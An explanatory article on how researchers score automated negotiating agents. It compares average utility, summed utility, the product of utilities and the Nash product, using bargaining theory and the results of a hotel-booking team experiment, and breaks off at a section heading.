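# Joint utility and average utility as scores for negotiating agents, and what long-term relationships change

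## What do negotiation researchers mean by average utility and joint utility?

Automated negotiation is a branch of computer science in which software agents bargain over deals for the people or organisations they represent. Vente, Kimmig and colleagues (2020) report uses in electronic commerce and in sharing power across smart grids in their literature review, *The current state of automated negotiation theory*. To compare agents, most researchers start from utility, a number, usually between 0 and 1, for how much a party values an outcome. Average utility measures what an agent gets for its own side. Joint utility combines what all the parties get into a single number. Both terms cover more than one formula, and the choice of formula can change which agent scores higher.

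### A hotel booking as an example

In *Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders*, Sanchez-Anguix, Aydoğan and colleagues (2016) tested software agents on a case in which three friends bargain with a hotel in Rome over a week's stay. The two sides have to settle four matters, which negotiation researchers call issues: the price per person, the cancellation fee, the date by which the friends must pay in full, and a discount at the hotel bar. All three friends want a low price, a low fee, a late payment date and a large discount, and the hotel wants the opposite on every issue. The parties differ in how much each issue matters to them, so each party has its own set of weights for the issues, which add up to 1.

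| Party | Price | Cancellation fee | Payment deadline | Bar discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Friend 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Friend 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Hotel | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

To find what an offer is worth to a party, one rates each issue from 0 (the worst value for that party) to 1 (the best), multiplies each rating by the party's weight for the issue, and adds up the results:

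U(X) = w₁V₁(x₁) + w₂V₂(x₂) + w₃V₃(x₃) + w₄V₄(x₄)

Here x₁ to x₄ are the terms of the offer X, V₁ to V₄ are the ratings and w₁ to w₄ are the weights. This additive utility function is simple to compute, but it cannot represent a preference about one issue that depends on another. For example, a guest might mind the cancellation fee only when the price is high.

Suppose for simplicity that ratings change in a straight line, so the hotel loses whatever the friends gain on an issue. Splitting every issue down the middle then gives each of the four parties 0.50. They can do better by trading. In one such trade, the friends get their way on price and bar discount, the hotel chooses the payment date, and the cancellation fee is set four fifths of the way towards the figure the hotel wants. Friend 1 now gets 0.87, friends 2 and 3 get 0.55 each, and the hotel gets 0.65. Everyone is better off because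 the hotel gave up two issues it cares little about.

A deal is Pareto-optimal when any change that helps one party hurts another. The traded deal is Pareto-optimal, but the even split is not. A Pareto-optimal deal can still be unfair. For example, a deal that gives the friends everything they want is Pareto-optimal, because any change that helps the hotel would hurt the friends.

The parties negotiate under fixed rules, usually the alternating-offers protocol. One side makes a complete offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counteroffer or walks away. In the hotel experiment, software called a mediator represents the friends and gathers their views between offers, so the hotel seems to face a single opponent. If the two sides don't agree within 180 seconds, both get a utility of 0.

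That last rule sets the disagreement outcome, which is what each party gets if there is no deal. A party's reservation value is the utility of this outcome to that party, and a sensible party turns down any offer worth less. If the friends had a standing offer from a second hotel worth 0.4 to them, their reservation value would be 0.4. Some studies also penalize delay by multiplying a deal's utility by a discount factor that shrinks over time.

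### How fast an agent gives way

Each side normally keeps its weights to itself, so neither can simply calculate a good compromise and propose it. Agents instead open with high demands and lower them over time. Many follow a rule that depends only on the clock. Each friend in the hotel experiment uses this one:

s(t) = 1 − (1 − RU) × (t/T)^(1/β)

In the formula, s(t) is the utility that the agent demands at time t, T is the deadline and RU is the reservation value. The agent starts by demanding 1, the utility of its best possible outcome, and at the deadline it will settle for RU. The parameter β determines how the demand falls between these two values. If β is 1, the demand falls in a straight line. If β is below 1, the agent concedes mostly near the deadline, which researchers call a Boulware strategy, and if β is above 1, it concedes mostly early on.

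Suppose the reservation value is 0 and the session is half over, at 90 seconds. A Boulware agent with β = 0.2 has conceded one half to the fifth power, or 0.03, so it still demands 0.97. A fast conceder with β = 2 has conceded the square root of one half, or 0.71, so it demands only 0.29. The Boulware agent makes most of its concessions near the end. With 18 seconds left, it demands 0.41, while the fast conceder would accept 0.05. If the two negotiated with each other, the conceder would give away nearly everything before the Boulware agent conceded much.

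Many agents also react to what the other side does. Baarslag, Hindriks and Jonker (2011), in *Towards a Quantitative Concession-Based Classification Method of Negotiation Strategies*, classified agents by running each one against two simple opponents. One was a hardliner that repeated its own ideal offer until time ran out, and the other lowered its demands at a constant rate. They measured the agent's concession rate in each session, which is the largest concession it made at any point as a share of the largest it could have made. An agent that never concedes scores 0, and one that offers the opponent's ideal outcome scores 1. The test covered 13 strategies, including all seven entrants to the 2010 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), a yearly contest between research groups.

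| Type | Behaviour | Example | Rate against the conceding opponent | Rate against the hardliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitor | Hardly yields to anyone | Agent K | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Matcher | Yields only if the other side does | Simple Nice Tit for Tat | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Conceder | Yields whatever the other side does | Agent Smith | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Inverter | Yields only if the other side does not | Yushu | 0.11 | 0.95 |

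Baarslag and colleagues admit that the borders between the types are arbitrary. For example, they class an agent called FSEGA as an inverter, although its rate of 0.33 against the conceding opponent is not far below the matcher's. A Boulware agent is also an inverter rather than a competitor, because it holds out while a conceding opponent gives way (0.14) but concedes completely to a hardliner as the deadline approaches (1.00).

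### Average utility

Researchers mostly get their scores from simulated tournaments. A program such as Genius, the simulator behind ANAC, pairs the agents with one another, has each pair negotiate in one or more made-up scenarios, and repeats the sessions because many agents behave partly at random. The textbook *Introduction to Automated Negotiation* by de Jonge (2025) comes with its own simulator, NegoSim. Agents usually play both roles in a scenario, such as buyer and seller, so that no agent benefits from having the easier side. The simulator has every party's utility function, and when a session ends it applies each function to the agreed terms and records the results.

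Average utility is usually the mean of an agent's own results over all these sessions, but the score depends heavily on whether failed sessions count. *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022) reports one average over all negotiations and another over only those that ended in a deal. The two can differ widely, as a tournament in *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (2020) shows. An agent that never lowered its demands closed a deal in 49.6% of its sessions and had an average utility of 0.496. With failures counted as 0, every deal it made was worth about 1 to it. A conceding agent closed a deal in 96.4% of its sessions and averaged 0.577, or about 0.60 per deal. The conceding agent therefore did better over all sessions, but the agent that never conceded would be far ahead if only successful sessions counted.

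The term has a second sense in studies of teams. In the hotel experiment, "average utility" starts as the mean over the three friends in one session, excluding the hotel's utility. The traded deal gives the friends 0.87, 0.55 and 0.55, for a team average of 0.66. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues then average these team averages over ten sessions for each pairing of team and opponent, so their published figures can be high even if one friend did badly.

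Vente and colleagues also point out that average utility is meaningful only relative to a particular utility function. If one agent uses a function u and another uses ten times u, they will make identical decisions, but the second will seem to perform far better. Putting all utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 removes this discrepancy, but scores can still be hard to compare across scenarios. Baarslag and colleagues note that the possible results may all lie between 0.9 and 1 in a very cooperative scenario, but can range from 0.2 to 1 in a competitive one. An average of 0.9 would be poor in the first scenario and excellent in the second.

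Average utility is by far the most common measure. The survey *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (2016), which covers methods for predicting the other side's preferences and behavior, lists 36 works that use it and 15 that use joint utility. *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (2022) explains that negotiators usually act in their own interest and designers build agents to match. An agent's own utility is also easier to measure. In a real market, an agent can calculate what a deal is worth to its owner but can only estimate what it is worth to the other side, and nobody can compute a joint score without that second figure. Simulators don't have this problem, and competitions have made some use of that. For example, ANAC's 2018 league for repeated negotiations among several parties had a separate category for the good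 of the whole group.

### Joint utility

Vente and colleagues list joint utility among the measures of fairness and say it can in some ways "compensate for exploitation". Exploitation here means taking nearly all the available value from a party that concedes or is less well informed. Whether joint utility does compensate for this depends on how it is calculated, and the literature contains at least three formulas.

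According to the 2016 survey, most authors add up the parties' utilities. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues instead multiply the utilities of the three friends and the hotel. From here on, "joint utility" means this product unless stated otherwise. The third version is the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product for two parties and the fourth root for four.

The formulas give different results even in the hotel example. A third possible deal, besides the even split and the traded deal, is lopsided. The friends get everything they want except on the cancellation fee, which moves one tenth of the way towards the hotel's ideal.

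| Deal | Friends' utilities | Hotel's utility | Team average | Sum | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Traded | 0.87, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 2.62 | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Lopsided | 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 2.97 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

The lopsided deal has the highest sum of the three, as well as the highest team average, but it has the lowest product because one factor is close to zero.

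The product and the geometric mean always rank single deals in the same order, because taking a root never changes which of two positive numbers is larger. But they can rank agents differently when scores are averaged over a tournament. For example, if one agent's two sessions both end with products of 0.25 and a rival's end with 0.49 and 0.04, the rival has the higher average product (0.265 against 0.25), but the first agent has the higher average geometric mean (0.50 against 0.45). The product also shrinks as parties join. Two parties with utilities of 0.50 each have a joint utility of 0.25, and four such parties have 0.06, so researchers cannot compare joint utilities between studies with different numbers of parties. The geometric mean is 0.50 in both cases.

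When price is the only issue, some researchers use a variant that the 2016 survey calls normalised joint utility. It multiplies the seller's gain by the buyer's gain, each measured from the worst price that party would accept, and divides by the square of the distance between those two prices. If the hotel will not go below 80 euros a night and a guest will not go above 120, a price of 100 gives 20 × 20 / 1,600 = 0.25, the highest value possible. A price of 118 gives 38 × 2 / 1,600, or about 0.05. Unlike the plain product, this version counts only what each party gains over having no deal.

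Other papers use the same formulas under different names. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), a study of language models as negotiators, calls the sum utilitarian social welfare, the smallest single utility egalitarian social welfare, and the product Nash social welfare, after the mathematician John Nash. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) also uses both the utilitarian sum and the Nash product. In the 2020 tournament with the hardliner, "social welfare" without an adjective means the sum. Anyone comparing results from two papers therefore has to check the formulas first.

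The argument for reporting joint utility alongside an agent's own average utility is that a deal can affect later negotiations. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues argue that a party that has been exploited once may be reluctant to negotiate with the same opponent again. If so, a strategy that earns the most in single negotiations could earn less over a long relationship than one that leaves more for the other side.

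## Why multiply the parties' utilities instead of adding them?

Most researchers who report a joint score add the parties' utilities. The argument for multiplying them comes largely from bargaining theory, a branch of economics that studies what deal two parties should reach. To see the difference, suppose an agent and its opponent can agree on one of three deals, and both get 0 if they fail to agree.

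| Deal | Agent's utility | Opponent's utility | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1.25 | 0.285 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.360 |
| R | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.15 | 0.315 |

P is the best deal for the agent and has the highest sum, but Q has the highest product. All three deals are Pareto-optimal, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish them.

If the parties move from Q to P, the agent gains 0.35 and the opponent loses 0.30, so the sum rises by 0.05. The product depends on proportional changes. The agent's utility rises by 58% but the opponent's falls by half, and 1.58 × 0.5 is 0.79, so the product falls by 21%. If a change halves one party's utility, the product rises only if the other party's utility more than doubles.

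### Nash's bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how much two people should expect to gain from the chance to make a deal. He assumed that both are rational and equally skilled at bargaining, and that each knows the other's preferences. He drew every possible agreement as a point on a graph, with one party's utility on each axis, and set the disagreement outcome at zero for both. The parties can also agree to a lottery, such as a coin toss between P and R, which would be worth 0.70 to the agent and 0.50 to the opponent on average. Lotteries fill in the space between the separate deals, so the set of points is convex, meaning it has no gaps or dents.

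A solution, in Nash's sense, is a rule that selects one point from any set of this kind. Nash wrote down conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, lists four of these conditions, or axioms:

- Pareto optimality: the parties choose a Pareto-optimal deal.
- Symmetry: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility.
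- Scale invariance: the units in which a party measures its utility, and the point it counts as zero, make no difference to the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the parties would choose a deal from a large set, they would also choose it from a smaller set that still contains it.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein, in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, use money to explain the last two conditions. Two agents dividing $100 should reach the same split even if one counts in dollars and the other in cents. And if they would divide 10,000 cents evenly, they should still divide $100 evenly when they can use only whole dollars, which rules out splits such as $49.99 and $50.01.

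The only rule that satisfies all four axioms is to choose the deal with the largest Nash product, which multiplies the parties' gains over the disagreement outcome:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of the deal, and d₁ and d₂ are the reservation values.

The example can illustrate Nash's proof. With lotteries allowed, the point with the highest product is close to Q: a lottery with a one-in-seven chance of P, and Q otherwise. It is worth 0.650 to the agent and 0.557 to the opponent, for a product of 0.362. Nash first changes the units so that this best point becomes (1, 1), as scale invariance permits. In the new units, P is worth 1.46 to the agent and 0.54 to the opponent, Q is worth 0.92 and 1.08, and R is worth 0.69 and 1.26. The two values add up to 2 for both P and Q, and to 1.95 for R.

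The two utilities at any available point add up to at most 2. If they added up to more, a lottery with a small chance of that point, and (1, 1) otherwise, would have a product above 1, so (1, 1) would not have the highest product. Nash then considers a larger set of agreements, a square that contains all the real ones, is symmetric between the two parties and is bounded by the line where the utilities add up to 2. Symmetry and Pareto optimality leave only (1, 1) as the solution for the square. Since the real set also contains (1, 1), the last axiom makes it the solution there too.

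Nash's theorem identifies the best deal in a set but does not measure how much worse the others are, so averaging products over a tournament goes beyond what Nash proved. The theorem also relies on lotteries, which many simulated negotiations do not allow. Zlotkin and Rosenschein do not assume a convex set either, and they treat the deal with the highest product simply as a reasonable outcome where it applies.

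### A way to reach the same deal by haggling

Nash's axioms describe the final deal but not the offers that lead to it. In 1930, the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen had suggested that the party less willing to risk a breakdown should make the next concession. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes how software agents can apply this rule. In each round, both agents propose a deal, and each can either repeat its last proposal or make one the other likes better. They agree as soon as one offers the other at least as much as it is asking for. If both repeat their last proposals, the talks fail.

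Zeuthen measured willingness to risk a breakdown by dividing what a party would lose by accepting the other side's proposal by what it would lose if the talks failed. When failure is worth 0, this is:

Z = (utility of own proposal − utility of the other side's proposal) / utility of own proposal

Suppose the agent opens with P and the opponent with R. The agent's Z is (0.95 − 0.45) / 0.95, or 0.53, and the opponent's is (0.70 − 0.30) / 0.70, or 0.57. The agent is slightly less willing to risk a breakdown, so it concedes and proposes Q. Now the agent's Z is 0.25 and the opponent's is 0.14, so the opponent has to concede, and they agree on Q.

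The party whose proposal has the lower product always concedes. The agent's Z is 1 − 0.45/0.95, and the opponent's is 1 − 0.30/0.70, so the agent's Z is lower exactly when its ratio is higher, or 0.45/0.95 > 0.30/0.70. Multiplying both ratios by 0.95 × 0.70 gives 0.45 × 0.70 > 0.95 × 0.30, where the left side is the product for the opponent's proposal and the right side is the product for the agent's. As Endriss notes, two agents that both follow the rule will end up with the deal that has the highest product.

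Harsanyi (1956), in *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games*, gave a reason for following the rule. By insisting on P, the agent gets 0.95 if the opponent gives in and 0 if the opponent refuses. Accepting R guarantees 0.45, so insisting has the higher expected utility only if the chance of a refusal is below 0.53, which is the agent's Z. Z is therefore the largest risk of failure that a party can sensibly take. The argument ignores the case where both sides accept each other's proposals at once, but Endriss shows that including it leads to the same rule.

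The rule has a weakness just before the parties would agree. If both are equally willing to risk a breakdown at that point, the rule requires both to concede, but either could do better by standing firm while the other concedes.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein imagine companies that build competing agents and have to agree on common rules of negotiation beforehand. Among rules that treat all agents alike and give none of them a reason to change strategy, they prefer those that lead to the deal with the highest product of utilities, with ties broken by the highest sum. They call these rules product-maximising mechanisms. The simplest is the one-step protocol, in which each agent submits a single proposal and the proposal with the higher product becomes the deal. An agent can then do no better than to propose the product-maximising deal it likes most, so even entirely selfish agents reach a deal that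 maximises the product.

However, such rules depend on the preferences agents report. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, two agents have to rearrange some blocks, which involves an easy job requiring 2 units of work and a hard job requiring 6. One agent would do up to 3 units of work to reach its goal and the other up to 6, so the deal creates 1 unit of value. Maximising the product of their utilities means splitting that unit equally on average, so they draw lots with odds that give the agent that cares less the easy job seven times out of eight. An agent therefore has a reason to understate how much it cares. A joint score based on the parties' own reports would be open to the same manipulation, but a score from a simulator would not.

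### What happens when the units change

Now suppose the opponent rates deals from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1. Its preferences are the same, but the sums become 3.95 for P, 6.60 for Q and 7.45 for R, so R now has the highest sum instead of P. The products are all multiplied by ten, to 2.85 for P, 3.60 for Q and 3.15 for R, so Q still has the highest product.

A utility function describes only one party's preferences. The opponent's function shows that the opponent likes Q twice as much as P, measured from having no deal, but not whether 0.60 means as much to the opponent as it does to the agent. Adding the two utilities requires an assumption about how they compare, which multiplying them avoids, at least when choosing between deals in a single negotiation.

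A defender of the sum can reply that researchers should rescale the utilities first. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions* (Miyagawa, 2002) considers a family of solutions that set each party's best outcome to 1 and its disagreement outcome to 0. One of these, the relative utilitarian solution, maximises the sum of the rescaled utilities. In the example, this means dividing the agent's utilities by 0.95 and the opponent's by 0.70. The sums are then 1.43 for P, 1.49 for Q and 1.47 for R, so Q wins, and multiplying the opponent's original utilities by 10 no longer affects the result.

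But the rescaled sum depends on deals that nobody would choose. Suppose we add a deal T that is worth 0.05 to the agent and 0.90 to the opponent. The opponent's best outcome is now 0.90, so the researcher must divide the opponent's utilities by 0.90 instead of 0.70. The sums become 1.33 for P and 1.30 for Q. Adding T has moved P above Q, even though T has a lower sum and a lower product than any of the other deals. The order of P, Q and R by product stays the same.

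The product's scale invariance covers a change of unit or zero point, but not a change in the shape of the utility function. Kıbrıs gives the example of a candidate country negotiating with the European Union over the tariff it will charge on European goods, on a scale from 0 to 1. If each side's utility is linear in the tariff, Nash's solution is a tariff of 1/2. If the candidate dislikes risk, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, the solution falls to 1/3. In the three-deal example, taking the square root of the opponent's utilities gives P the highest product (0.52, against 0.46 for Q), even though the opponent still likes P least. A researcher who makes up utility functions for a simulation can therefore affect which deal has the highest joint utility.

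### Subtracting the disagreement outcome

So far neither party has had anything to fall back on. Suppose the opponent now has another offer worth 0.50, which becomes its reservation value. It will refuse P, which gives it only 0.30. Q gives the agent a gain of 0.60 and the opponent a gain of 0.10, for a Nash product of 0.06. R gives them gains of 0.45 and 0.20, for a Nash product of 0.09. R is now the best deal, although Q still has the higher joint utility.

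| Score | No outside offer | Opponent's utilities × 10 | Opponent's reservation value 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own utility | P | P | Q |
| Sum | P | R | Q |
| Joint utility (plain product) | Q | Q | Q |
| Nash product | Q | Q | R |

Joint utility equals the Nash product only when the disagreement outcome is worth 0 to everyone. Otherwise joint utility counts value that the parties would have had anyway. The sum has a similar problem, because subtracting 0.50 from the opponent's utility in every deal lowers all the sums by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. The outside offer therefore affects which deal has the highest sum only by eliminating P.

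Before multiplying, a researcher has to remove the deals that a party would refuse, because two losses multiplied together give a positive number. For example, a deal that left each party 0.20 below its reservation value would have a product of 0.04.

Whether the opponent deserves a better deal because it has another offer is a separate question. Kıbrıs notes that a bargaining solution can be read as a description of what negotiators will do or as an arbitrator's advice about what they should do. R is plausible as a description, since the opponent can walk away and take its other offer, but it is less obviously fair because it preserves whatever advantage a party had before the negotiation.

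### Zeros and teams

If any party's utility is 0, the product is 0, however well everyone else does. This makes the product a sensitive but crude test for exploitation, because a deal that gives one party everything and the other nothing scores the same as an impasse. The geometric mean keeps scores readable when there are many parties, but any root of 0 is still 0. The product is also sensitive to small changes in low utilities. Raising one party's utility from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the product, and so does raising it from 0.40 to 0.80. If the utilities are only estimates, a tiny error in the worst-off party's utility can change the score more than a large error in anyone else's.

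Teams raise another difficulty. Suppose the agent's side is a team of three people who all value the deals equally, and a researcher multiplies all four utilities. The team's utility then enters three times:

u × u × u × v = u³ × v

P now scores 0.257, Q 0.130 and R 0.064. The product ranks P first by a wide margin, even though multiplying was supposed to protect the opponent. If u and v had to add up to 1, the product would be highest at u = 0.75 and v = 0.25. With n identical team members, it would be highest when the team's share is n/(n + 1).

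In bargaining theory, such unequal exponents represent unequal bargaining power. Kıbrıs notes that these weighted versions of Nash's rule keep all of his axioms except symmetry. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, studied them together with copies of the same bargainer, and a team of like-minded members is effectively a set of such copies. A researcher who wants to treat the two sides equally can multiply the geometric mean of the team's utilities by the opponent's utility, which gives Q the highest score again. Counting every member separately makes sense for measuring how well all the people involved did, but the score then no longer measures fairness between the sides. The hotel experiment multiplies all four utilities, so its joint scores give the friends' side more weight.

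### The main alternatives

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept three of Nash's axioms but rejected independence of irrelevant alternatives. Their rule gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could each gain from any deal the other side would accept. With lotteries between the original three deals, the agent gets 0.699 and the opponent gets 0.515, which is 74% of each party's maximum.

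Kalai and Smorodinsky object that choosing by the product can leave a party worse off when its options improve. Adding a deal S, worth 0.85 to the agent and 0.43 to the opponent, to P, Q and R does not change either party's best result, and it lets the opponent get more than before whenever the agent demands between 0.60 and 0.95. But S has a product of 0.366, just above Q's 0.360, so choosing by the product now cuts the opponent's utility from 0.60 to 0.43. With lotteries, the opponent's utility still falls, but only from 0.557 to 0.504. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule with lotteries, it rises from 0.515 to 0.524.

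Defenders of the product can point to deal T, worth 0.05 to the agent and 0.90 to the opponent. Adding T to the original three deals raises the opponent's utility under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule from 0.515 to 0.585, even though the agent would hardly agree to T. Kalai and Smorodinsky's supporters would say this is right, because a party with better prospects has a stronger claim. There is no neutral way to settle this, and Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, notes that Nash himself had some misgivings about the axiom by 1953. For scoring, the product has a practical advantage because it requires only the utilities of the deal and the reservation values, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule also requires each party's best possible result. In a simulator where every party's utility runs from 0 for no deal to 1 for its best outcome, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule simply compares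 deals by the lower of the two utilities.

The equal-gains rule, which goes back to Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977), selects the best deal at which both parties gain the same amount. When only a few deals are possible, one can compare them by the smaller of the two parties' gains, which again favours Q. Kıbrıs shows that under the equal-gains rule, no party ever loses when more deals become possible. Neither the product nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule guarantees this. Supporters of the equal-gains rule can also object that under the product, a large gain for one party can make up for a loss to the worse-off one, as in the move from Q to S.

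The equal-gains rule works only if the parties' units are comparable. If the opponent rates deals from 0 to 10, the smallest gains are 0.95 in P, 0.60 in Q and 0.45 in R, so the rule switches from Q to P. Comparing deals by the smallest gain also ignores any improvement for the better-off party, so a deal worth 0.60 to both parties would score the same as one worth 0.60 and 0.95. Endriss describes the product as a compromise, because it rises both when the parties gain overall and when a transfer makes them more equal.

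The best argument for the sum is that it does not waste value, and one of Nash's own examples shows that the product can. Bill and Jack have no money but can swap some belongings. In the deal with the highest product, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat and gets a pen, a toy and a knife, which leaves Bill 12 units better off and Jack 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so Bill gives it up only to even out the gains. If he kept it, their gains would be 14 and 4, which would raise the total from 17 to 18 but lower the product from 60 to 56.

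If Bill and Jack had money, Bill could keep the ball and pay Jack instead. Nash shows that when both parties value money in proportion to the amount, they should make the swap with the highest total and share the profit equally. If the units in the example were dollars, Bill would pay Jack $5 and each would gain $9. Maximizing the sum then leads to the same trade as maximizing the product. The only difference is that the sum doesn't depend on how the money is divided. Without such payments, a high sum does not compensate the opponent that gets 0.30 in deal P.

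### One deal or many

Parties that meet repeatedly can also compensate each other by taking turns. Suppose the two sides swap roles after each negotiation and always agree on P, so that each gets 0.95 half the time and 0.30 the other half. Each averages 0.625, which is better than the 0.60 they would get from Q every time. But a researcher who calculated the product for each deal and then averaged the products would get 0.285 for P and 0.360 for Q, and would therefore prefer Q, even though it is worse for both parties.

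The problem is clearest if the parties take turns winning everything. Every deal then has a product of 0, so the average product is 0. But each party's average utility is 0.50, and multiplying these averages gives 0.25, as much as if they had split everything evenly each time. In general, the two calculations differ by the covariance of the parties' utilities, which measures whether they rise and fall together:

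average of products = product of averages + covariance

When the parties take turns, one does well when the other does badly, so the covariance is negative (here −0.25) and the average product is lower. Impasses make the covariance positive and raise the average product, because both parties do badly at the same time. If half of all negotiations fail and the other half give both sides 0.80, the average product is 0.32. This is higher than the 0.25 they would get by always splitting evenly, even though each party averages 0.40 instead of 0.50.

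Averaging the products makes more sense when an agent meets a different opponent each time, because an opponent that got nothing is no better off if the next one gets everything. When the same two parties keep dealing with each other, multiplying their average utilities better reflects how well both have done overall. Even then, they could usually do better than taking turns at winning everything. *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Anbarci and Sun, 2012) discusses an axiom called midpoint domination, which requires a deal to give each party at least as much utility as it would expect from a coin toss over who gets their favourite outcome. Nash's solution is the only one that satisfies both this axiom and the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

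Taking turns also requires trust, since the party that loses today has to believe that its turn will come. Zlotkin and Rosenschein exclude turn-taking from their model by assuming that each negotiation stands alone, so agents cannot make promises about later negotiations or expect their past behavior to affect how they are treated. Their argument for the product therefore does not depend on any benefit from repeat dealing, and it is not evidence that a higher product would bring an opponent back.

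## What happened when one experiment reported both scores?

Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues scored every team in the hotel experiment by both average utility and joint utility. Against four of the five opponents, the team with the highest average utility also had the highest joint utility. Against the fifth, the conceder Agent Smith, the teams with the highest average utility had the lowest joint utility.

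Sanchez-Anguix, Aydogan and colleagues (2012) presented a first version of the experiment at a workshop in Valencia, in *Analysis of Intra-Team Strategies for Teams Negotiating Against Competitor, Matchers, and Conceders*. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues published the extended version as a book chapter in January 2014, and a free copy of the paper went online only in 2016.

### How three friends make one decision

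The three friends behind the mediator have different priorities and must agree on what to offer and what to accept. The study compared four ways of doing this.

The simplest option is for one friend, picked at random, to represent the group without consulting anyone. In the experiment, this representative used the strategy of Agent K, which won the 2010 competition.

In a majority vote, the team accepts the hotel's offer if at least two friends find it good enough. When it is the team's turn to make an offer, each friend proposes one, and the mediator sends the proposal that the most friends approve. Each friend approves any proposal worth at least as much to them as their own.

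In a Borda vote, the team accepts an offer only if all three friends agree. To choose the team's own offer, each friend ranks the three proposals and gives two points to the best, one to the next and none to the last. The mediator sends the proposal with the most points, which may still be poor for one of the friends.

Under full unanimity, all three friends must also agree before the team accepts an offer, but the mediator builds the team's own offers one issue at a time. It starts with the issues that seem to matter least to the hotel, judging by where the hotel conceded most in its first few offers. On each issue, the friends who are not yet satisfied name the value they need, and the mediator takes the most demanding one. A friend drops out once the terms so far meet its demand. When all have dropped out, the hotel gets its ideal terms on the remaining issues.

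For example, suppose each friend demands a utility of 0.50 and the mediator has judged the hotel's priorities correctly. The mediator begins with the price, which matters least to the hotel. All three friends ask for the lowest price, which gives friend 1 a utility of 0.50, so friend 1 stops making demands. The other two ask for the full bar discount, which brings friend 2 to 0.50 and friend 3 to 0.45. Friend 3 then needs the latest payment date to reach 0.50. Nobody has any demands left, so the hotel gets the cancellation fee it wants.

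This deal is worth 0.90, 0.75 and 0.50 to the friends, because friends 1 and 2 also benefit from terms that others asked for. The hotel gets 0.50. The team's average utility is 0.72 and the joint utility is 0.17. The method works only if all the friends agree on which direction each issue should move, as they do here.

### The sessions

Except for the representative, the friends lower their demands based on the time elapsed. Sanchez-Anguix and colleagues tested two concession speeds for each of the other three methods. In the faster teams, each friend's β was a random number between 0.5 and 0.99, and in the very slow teams it was between 0.01 and 0.4. Both are Boulware strategies, but two minutes into the three-minute session, a friend with a reservation value of 0 demands 0.42 if its β is 0.75 and 0.87 if its β is 0.2.

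With the representative, this makes seven teams. Each negotiated ten times with each of five agents from the 2010 and 2011 competitions, for 350 sessions in all. The team made the first offer in half of them.

Three of the opponents were competitors. IAMcrazyHaggler makes only offers that are worth a lot to itself and ignores the time. IAMhaggler builds a model of the other side and adjusts what it will accept. Agent K lowers its target according to the average and spread of the offers it receives. The fourth opponent, Nice Tit for Tat, was a matcher.

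Agent Smith, which finished last of the seven entrants in 2010, was the only conceder. It first asks for its ideal deal and then concedes steadily. As the session approaches the two-minute mark, it proposes the best offer it has received so far. Technical problems kept inverters out of the study.

### The results

The table shows each team's average utility, followed by the joint utility, for four of the opponents.

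| Team | IAMcrazyHaggler | Agent K | Nice Tit for Tat | Agent Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity, faster | 0.19 / 0.005 | 0.29 / 0.03 | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.68 / 0.16 |
| Unanimity, very slow | 0.16 / 0.004 | 0.65 / 0.15 | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.97 / 0.04 |
| Representative | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.11 | 0.70 / 0.15 | 0.86 / 0.09 |
| Majority vote, faster | 0.14 / 0.002 | 0.36 / 0.04 | 0.45 / 0.07 | 0.57 / 0.10 |
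| Majority vote, very slow | 0.08 / 0.001 | 0.57 / 0.10 | 0.44 / 0.04 | 0.98 / 0.02 |

The Borda teams did about as well as the majority-vote teams. Against IAMhaggler, the very slow unanimous team came first on both scores, with 0.42 and 0.06.

Against Agent Smith, ranking the teams by joint utility almost reverses their ranking by average utility. All three very slow teams had average utilities of 0.97 or 0.98, with no statistically significant difference between them, but their joint utilities were only 0.02 to 0.04. The faster unanimous team had an average utility of 0.68 and the highest joint utility, 0.16.

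Agent Smith's behavior explains why it matters so much how fast the team concedes. Agent Smith concedes while the very slow friends are still demanding nearly everything. If there is no deal by about two minutes, it proposes the best offer it has received, which is one of the team's own. A unanimous team will accept, since its members demand no more than they did when they made the offer. The result therefore depends on how much the team has conceded by then, and a very slow team has conceded little.

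### Why the scores agree against the other opponents

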